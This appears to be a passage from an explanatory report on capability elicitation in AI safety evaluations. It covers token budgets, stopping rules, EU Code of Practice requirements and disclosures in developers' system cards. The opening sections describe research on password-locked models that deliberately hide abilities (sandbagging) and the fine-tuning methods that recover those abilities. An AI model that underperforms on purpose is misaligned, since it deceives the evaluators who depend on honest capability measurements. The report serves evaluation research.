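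In the coding test, a seven-billion-parameter model imitated the poor answers of a one-billion-parameter model. Other tests used mathematics, explanations of faulty code and multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning the locked model on a few good examples usually recovered most of the hidden ability. A single example was often enough for tasks with long answers, but the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples from one subject often unlocked the model's ability in other subjects, even when each subject had its own password.

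When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model learned to do better than Llama but stayed below its full ability, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from tests of Claude 3, in which Anthropic used examples from an earlier Claude to elicit dangerous capabilities.

They also tried reinforcement learning for cases where nobody can write a good example but software can check the answers. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds of writing 640 solutions and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the ability on code and explanations. It did worse on mathematics when the imitated model was so weak that the locked model rarely found a correct solution to learn from. Agents could have the same problem on very long tasks, where they may never succeed at first.

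The locked models were a poor test of prompting because the researchers hadn't tried to make them resist it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) added a second training method, circuit breaking, to the password lock. On code generation, the resulting model resisted prompting but not fine-tuning, according to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026).

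*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when one team hid abilities in some models and another team tested them. Prompting was unreliable, but training on one correct example of the evaluation task restored the full performance of every locked model. Training on examples from tasks where no abilities had been hidden didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise found that training on a subject they hadn't locked did little, so the training examples should resemble the tasks in the final test.

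Training sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not hiding any ability. This made it harder for the team to identify the locked models, but it helps evaluators who want the best achievable score. But fine-tuning can also lower scores. When Finke and colleagues trained an ordinary model for two steps on a weaker model's answers, the share of hard software flaws it found fell from 71% to 24%. Evaluators should therefore include the original model among the configurations they test.

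A method that recovers an ability locked behind a password may not work when a model fails for natural reasons. The password may act as a simple switch that training can easily flip, whereas a real ability may depend on context in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Their locked models had also practised the hidden skill and had learned to imitate a weak model trained on strong answers, both of which may have made the ability easier to recover. Finke and colleagues argue more generally that success with a model whose hidden abilities are easy to recover is weak evidence about harder cases.

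Password locks also don't reveal what a better scaffold or a new tool could add, because they hide only what the model could already do with the right prompt. They are most useful for finding faults in an evaluation. METR suggests running the whole evaluation procedure on a locked model and checking that the lock doesn't change the final score. If the model solves 20% of tasks when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, the procedure has recovered three-quarters of the hidden ability. An evaluator with that result should improve the procedure before trusting a low score from an ordinary model.

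### Spending less on large budgets

With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average, so many organisations could afford a study like the one in the worked example. Staff can cost as much as the runs. Three weeks of one engineer's time costs $18,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR used for the NanoGPT study. Studies of very long tasks cost far more. Epoch AI's 19-day run cost $2,600, and at that price, five runs on each of 100 tasks would cost $1.3 million for a single configuration.

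One way to save money is to continue only some of the unfinished runs. Suppose 500 runs have a limit of 10 million tokens and 300 succeed. The evaluator picks 50 of the other 200 at random and lets them continue to 50 million tokens, and ten of these succeed. The estimated success rate at 50 million tokens is then

60% + 40% × 10/50 = 68%

Continuing all 200 runs could have used another 8 billion tokens, whereas the sample used at most 2 billion. Sampling adds a margin of error of at least four points, and the method works only if the scaffold can resume a run exactly where it stopped. The sample must also be random, because continuing the most promising runs would make the estimate too high.

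Predicting the results of large budgets from small ones would be cheaper still. AISI called for such methods in March 2026, suggesting that evaluators could extrapolate performance curves, and reported in July that it was developing some. Extrapolation can go badly wrong. Extending agent Q's curve from $16 to $32, for example, predicts a score of 85%, but Q reaches 72%. It can also miss an ability completely, as it would have on The Last Ones, where no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. The number of steps completed would have been a better guide there.

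Evaluators can test a forecasting method on long runs they already have. They fit a curve to the scores over the first 10 million tokens, predict the score at 50 million and compare the prediction with the actual score. A method that works on last year's models may still underestimate this year's, because newer models have tended to gain more from large token budgets.

AISI's work on "minimum informative budgets" addresses the more modest question of how large a token budget must be before a low score is informative about the model. If a model's reach (the share of tasks it solves in at least two runs) is 40% at 5 million tokens, 52% at 10 million and 58% at both 20 and 40 million, the minimum informative budget is about 20 million tokens. The evaluator has to test beyond that budget to identify it, so the method saves money only if the figure also holds for other models or tasks.

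Reach also depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task has an 8% chance of at least two successes in five runs, but a 61% chance in 20 runs. A model can therefore seem to have reached its limit because the evaluator ran each task only a few times. Evaluators should compare budgets using the same number of runs at each.

### When to stop eliciting

The next prompt might work even after many others have failed. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, notes that negative results are hard to interpret because better prompting techniques keep appearing. If attempts at improvement were independent and equally likely to work, ten failures in a row would still be compatible with a 26% chance that the next one succeeds. After 30 failures, the figure is about 10%. Attempts by one team are less informative, since people who work together tend to overlook the same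 things.

A stopping rule therefore can't guarantee that the evaluator has found the best setup, but it can prevent people from stopping as soon as they like the result. Before tuning starts, the evaluator should decide how many attempts to make and how large an improvement would justify continuing. It is then defensible to stop once all of these conditions hold:

- The failed runs on the development tasks show no spurious failures that the team knows how to fix.
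- The agreed number of further attempts, some of them by people who didn't build the setup, has failed to raise the development score by the agreed amount at any budget of interest.
- The score on the longest tasks has stopped rising with the budget. If the money runs out first, the evaluator can stop but should report that the curve was still rising.

METR's rule for the development stage is looser in one respect. Once evaluators have fixed the spurious failures, they may stop after addressing the five most important causes of failure if new kinds keep appearing. This limits the evaluators' work, but new kinds of failure can also be a sign that the agent is getting further than before, in which case more tuning might improve its performance.

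The agreed improvement has to be larger than the noise. On Liu and Han's hard problems, 13% of outcomes changed when runs were repeated under the same conditions. At that rate, the measured difference between two equally good configurations on 50 tasks has a standard deviation of about five percentage points with one run per task, and 2.3 with five. A five-point threshold is therefore reasonable with five runs per task. With one run, an evaluator would often continue because of a lucky result or stop despite a real improvement.

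METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better. Ideally, a second team then tries to improve the results. If that team finds a large improvement after the evaluator has used the final tasks, the new setup should be tested on new tasks, because both teams may know which of the old ones the agent failed.

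## What budget and how much elicitation should a safety evaluation assume?

Evaluators who can't prove they have found the best setup still have to decide how hard to look for it. That depends on who would use the model, what they could spend and how much harm a wrong verdict would do. A budget that is enough to test what an ordinary customer could do with the model can be far too small to test what a criminal group could do.

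### One curve, four decisions

For the strongest models, AISI estimated an 80% time horizon on cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can do work that would take an expert 40 hours. To extend AISI's estimates, assume that the horizon keeps growing with the token budget at the same rate, that the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon (about the ratio on METR's software tasks), and that AI research tasks follow the same curve as cyber tasks.

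| Decision | Assumed budget per attempt | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Over the 40-hour limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 2.5 million tokens | 2 hours | 10 hours | No |
| Misuse with little money | 50 million tokens, wasteful scaffold | 6 hours | 28 hours | No, but close |
| Misuse by a well-funded group | At least 50 million tokens, good scaffold | At least 14 hours | At least 70 hours | Yes |
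| Automated research in a laboratory | 1 billion tokens | 14 to 98 hours | 70 to 490 hours | Unclear |

The longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours, so most of these figures are extrapolations that only illustrate the reasoning.

Ordinary customers want an agent that usually works, at a price they would normally pay. The 80% horizon at a modest budget describes such an agent well, and at 2 hours the model is far from the limit.

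Someone with little money can still afford a large token budget. AISI paid about $10 for an average run with the 50-million-token limit and never more than $60, so a cap of 2.5 million is too low even for a poor attacker. Such an attacker is more likely to lack skill than money for tokens. In the table, the attacker's scaffold is assumed to waste three-quarters of its tokens, so 50 million tokens are only as useful as 12.5 million would be without the waste. The 50% horizon is then 28 hours. Increasing the budget to about 85 million tokens, costing between $17 and $100, would raise it to 40 hours. Alternatively, a better scaffold published by someone else would raise it to 70 hours.

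Attackers can also improve an agent cheaply without outside help. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a paper from Princeton University's technology-policy centre, CITP, lists five ways to do it, including making repeated attempts, allowing more steps per attempt, rewriting prompts after failures and fine-tuning the agent on its own successful runs. The researchers tried such methods on a set of security exercises with less than $36 of computing.

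A well-funded group may need only one success. If failed attempts leave no trace, it can keep trying, so a 50% chance per attempt is enough. It may also have resources that evaluators lack. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways to make a system more capable without a better base model: more inference compute, better scaffolds and similar enhancements, and restricted assets. Evaluators can buy more inference compute, but they can't test a model with restricted assets they don't have.

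The 80% horizon matters most for a laboratory that automates its own research, because its staff have to check the work and so need reliable agents. The laboratory can also spend far more per task. An engineer at $150 an hour would cost $6,000 for a 40-hour task. If the trend continues, the 80% horizon reaches 40 hours at about 250 million tokens, which would cost $50 to $300. If the curve flattens at 50 million tokens, the horizon stays at 14 hours. AISI reports that the latest models scored higher on its cyber tasks with more than 100 million tokens, which is evidence against an early plateau on those tasks. The laboratory would have to test at 250 million tokens or more to find out whether the trend continues on research tasks.

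### Curves, matched budgets and projections

One score can't serve all four decisions, so several researchers have proposed reporting performance at several budgets. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Noam Brown argued that single-number benchmarks obscure trends that matter for safety. Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's first reasoning models, proposed plotting performance against compute and updating companies' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic use with a lot of compute.

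When the decision an evaluation informs already sets a budget, evaluators can instead use that limit, tell the agent about it and report one score. This costs less than measuring a curve of scores across budgets, and it lets the agent plan its spending. But unless the score has already levelled off at that budget, the result may not hold for anyone who can spend more.

McFadyen and colleagues also recommend curves, with two conditions for interpreting them. Evaluators should compare generations of models under the same protocol and wide range of budgets, or account for the differences. They should also report choices such as the number of submissions and the kind of feedback, and justify them by the actor the evaluation is meant to represent. For example, oracle feedback suits an attacker who can see whether a break-in has worked, but is much less suitable for someone following advice on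 a laboratory procedure, whose mistakes may not show for weeks.

Giving every model the same number of tokens is the right choice for measuring progress, but a safety decision may need token budgets that differ between models. If one model's tokens cost a tenth as much as another's, an attacker with $100 can buy ten times as many. To compare fairly what that attacker could do with each model, evaluators would give each one $100 worth of tokens and the best scaffold available for it.

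Tommaso Cerruti's *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (May 2026) argues that a model that seems safe under limited test conditions may be unsafe once adversaries use more computation, for example by generating many versions of a prompt or using other models to improve their attacks. Cerruti assumes that adversaries are economically rational in their spending, so the evaluator has to ask how much an attack would be worth to them.

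In AISI's earlier illustration, a model succeeds 30% of the time with 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget adds a little over five percentage points. Suppose success is worth $100,000 to such an attacker and 50 million tokens cost $60. Each doubling is then worth about $5,000, so the attacker should keep doubling the budget until the next doubling would cost more than that. This happens after seven doublings, at 6.4 billion tokens, when the success rate would be about two-thirds. An evaluator who stopped at 50 million tokens would have used less than 1% of that budget.

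The projection is reliable only if the line stays straight, so it is better used as a reason to run a few longer tests than as the basis for a conclusion. If longer tests are impossible, evaluators should report the measured score and the projected range separately.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Providers may fulfil these duties by following a Code of Practice or by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Code covers elicitation in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission. The chapter's recitals acknowledge that a risk assessment should consider the computing resources available at inference time.

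The Code's appendix on model evaluations sets two minimum standards for elicitation (European Commission, 2025). Companies must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in their own risk scenarios, and they must match the scaffolds and tools they expect people to use with the model. They should use state-of-the-art methods, such as adjusting test-time compute, scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning the model and improving prompts. The Code doesn't specify a budget in tokens or dollars.

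Since companies write the risk scenarios, they largely choose the budget too. In the example above, a scenario about an unskilled amateur with $10 would put the model under the 40-hour limit, and one about an organised group would put it over. A regulator who reads only the score would not see that the choice of scenario determined it.

Companies must also include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and the Code lists under-elicitation among the reasons for one. The curve can help set the size of that margin. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after release, and after a cut that large, the same money buys five times as many tokens. At the growth rate in the example, that would raise the 80% horizon from 14 hours to about 40. A company that wants its verdict to still hold after such a price cut should therefore act when the measured horizon reaches about a third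 of the limit.

Under the Code, evaluation teams should have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Independent external evaluators should also get adequate time and resources.

Outside evaluators often work under much tighter limits. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they sometimes get days instead of weeks, and often share a single access point with other testers and quickly reach its usage caps. Running each of AISI's 71 cyber tasks five times, with up to 50 million tokens per run, could use 17.75 billion tokens. That is about 440,000 tokens a minute over four weeks, or 4.1 million a minute over three days. A rate limit can therefore cut off an evaluation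 even when nobody has set a token budget.

Companies have to tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model and what resources the evaluators had, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples are a useful but weak check. If a fifth of the runs hit the token limit, five random samples would include at least one of those runs about two times in three.

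The Code also requires companies to update their report after release if they have reason to think that more inference compute, new tools or further training has seriously weakened their case that the risks are acceptable. If a company makes such a change itself, it must finish the new assessment before customers get access.

The Code's provisions are weakest for automated research inside a laboratory. It requires the full assessment at least before a company places a model on the market. During development, companies carry out "lighter-touch" evaluations that don't have to meet the appendix's elicitation standards. They do this at trigger points, which they may define by inference compute, among other things. A laboratory could therefore use a new model on its own research for months before anyone had to test it with the budgets and scaffolds its researchers were using.

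### Company policies and system cards

Companies' policies leave a similar gap if they define a dangerous ability without a budget. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy in its original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds, such as for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. Once a model approaches a threshold, the developer has to protect the model's weights better and add safeguards to the deployed product. But whether a model is approaching a threshold can depend on how many tokens the evaluators allow, as the 40-hour example shows.

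Companies disclose some of these choices in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' disclosures with the Code's requirements.

| Company and model | Attempts and budgets | Scaffolds and other elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Five attempts on long-form virology questions; flexible token limits in cyber tests | Automatic summaries and resets in one cyber test; prompts revised after failures; a version trained not to refuse in weapons-related tests |
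| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 attempts on cyber exercises; repeated trials on software and machine-learning tasks | Versions trained not to refuse, scaffolds and prompting "where relevant", without saying in which tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests; 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours in machine-learning tests | Scaffolds with reasoning and reflection loops in several areas |

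For the other five developers, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the comparison found no mention of elicitation methods.

The three companies that did report their methods used very different numbers of attempts. An agent with an independent 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, 72% in 12 and 99.5% in 50. Readers can allow for this if they know the number of attempts, but they also need to know how long each attempt could last. Google DeepMind comes closest to reporting both, for its machine-learning tests. These tests used two arrangements that each add up to about 32 hours, so they show how dividing the same total time affects the result.

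None of the entries gives a total token limit or a cost. "Flexible token limits" could mean 2 million tokens or 200 million. The limit or cost is the most important missing number for someone trying to judge misuse by a group with a known budget.

### Thresholds based on training compute

Some laws use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide whether it needs scrutiny. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a model below such a threshold might catch up with one above it by using more computation on each task. A model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much computation on each task.

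An earlier version of the essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb for this exchange:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of inference compute

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the example works out at 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or nearly 27. MIRI later estimated that cutting training compute by a factor of ten takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25) more inference compute, which is almost the same rate.

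If a task costs $10 with a model at the threshold, it would cost about $250 with one trained on a tenth of the compute. A company with millions of tasks would never pay that, but a criminal with one task might. Ord therefore expects the danger to appear first where someone greatly scales up inference for a few important tasks, and warns that the extra inference could make stolen or open-weight models more useful for some kinds of misuse.

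Extra inference compute can't always make up for using a smaller model, however. Ord notes that many methods plateau however much computation is added. MIRI found that models trained with more compute scored higher at any inference budget, and that larger models gained more from each token on harder and longer tasks. Extra inference compute is therefore probably the poorest substitute for a larger model in the long, difficult attacks that regulators worry about most.

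Ord doesn't recommend abandoning the thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute. Ord's suggestions include a lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference, and regulation by measured ability, assuming a large inference budget. The AI Act would allow regulation by measured ability, but SB 53 would not. Adding inference compute to the threshold would be harder because the amount depends on how people use a model, so the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

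### Is the highest attainable score the right one?

Critics can object that maximal elicitation is expensive, has no natural stopping point and produces results that few people could reproduce. The cost objection is weak for tests like AISI's, where even long runs are cheap, but much stronger for tasks that take agents weeks.

Evaluators can reduce the cost by starting with a small token budget. If a model crosses the threshold with 2.5 million tokens, a larger budget can't change that result, so testing can stop. Only models that haven't crossed the threshold need the more expensive runs. A stopping rule fixed in advance limits the search for better setups, and the safety margin has to account for those the search may have missed.

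The objection about users is harder to answer. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that research should measure harmful capability uplift, which is how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. Suppose a beginner's chance of carrying out an attack rises from 1% to 20% with the model, while an expert group's rises from 60% to 70%. The model helps the beginner more, even though the group is more dangerous. An evaluator who reports only the best score an agent can reach would not measure either increase.

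Uplift studies are limited too, because they only measure what people can do with the tools they have on the day of the test. Skill matters less when the agent does most of the work, and one expert can publish a scaffold that thousands of beginners then use. The price of achieving a fixed benchmark score also falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. If the price of an attack falls about as fast, an attack that costs $1,000 at release would cost $100 to $200 a year later.

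A safety evaluation should give such later improvements more weight if the developer won't be able to respond to them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can start with a moderate margin, watch how people use the model, and restrict or withdraw it if a better scaffold appears. Published weights can't be taken back, so before releasing them a company should assume at least the budget and skill of a well-funded group, plus an allowance for cheaper computing and better scaffolds in later years.
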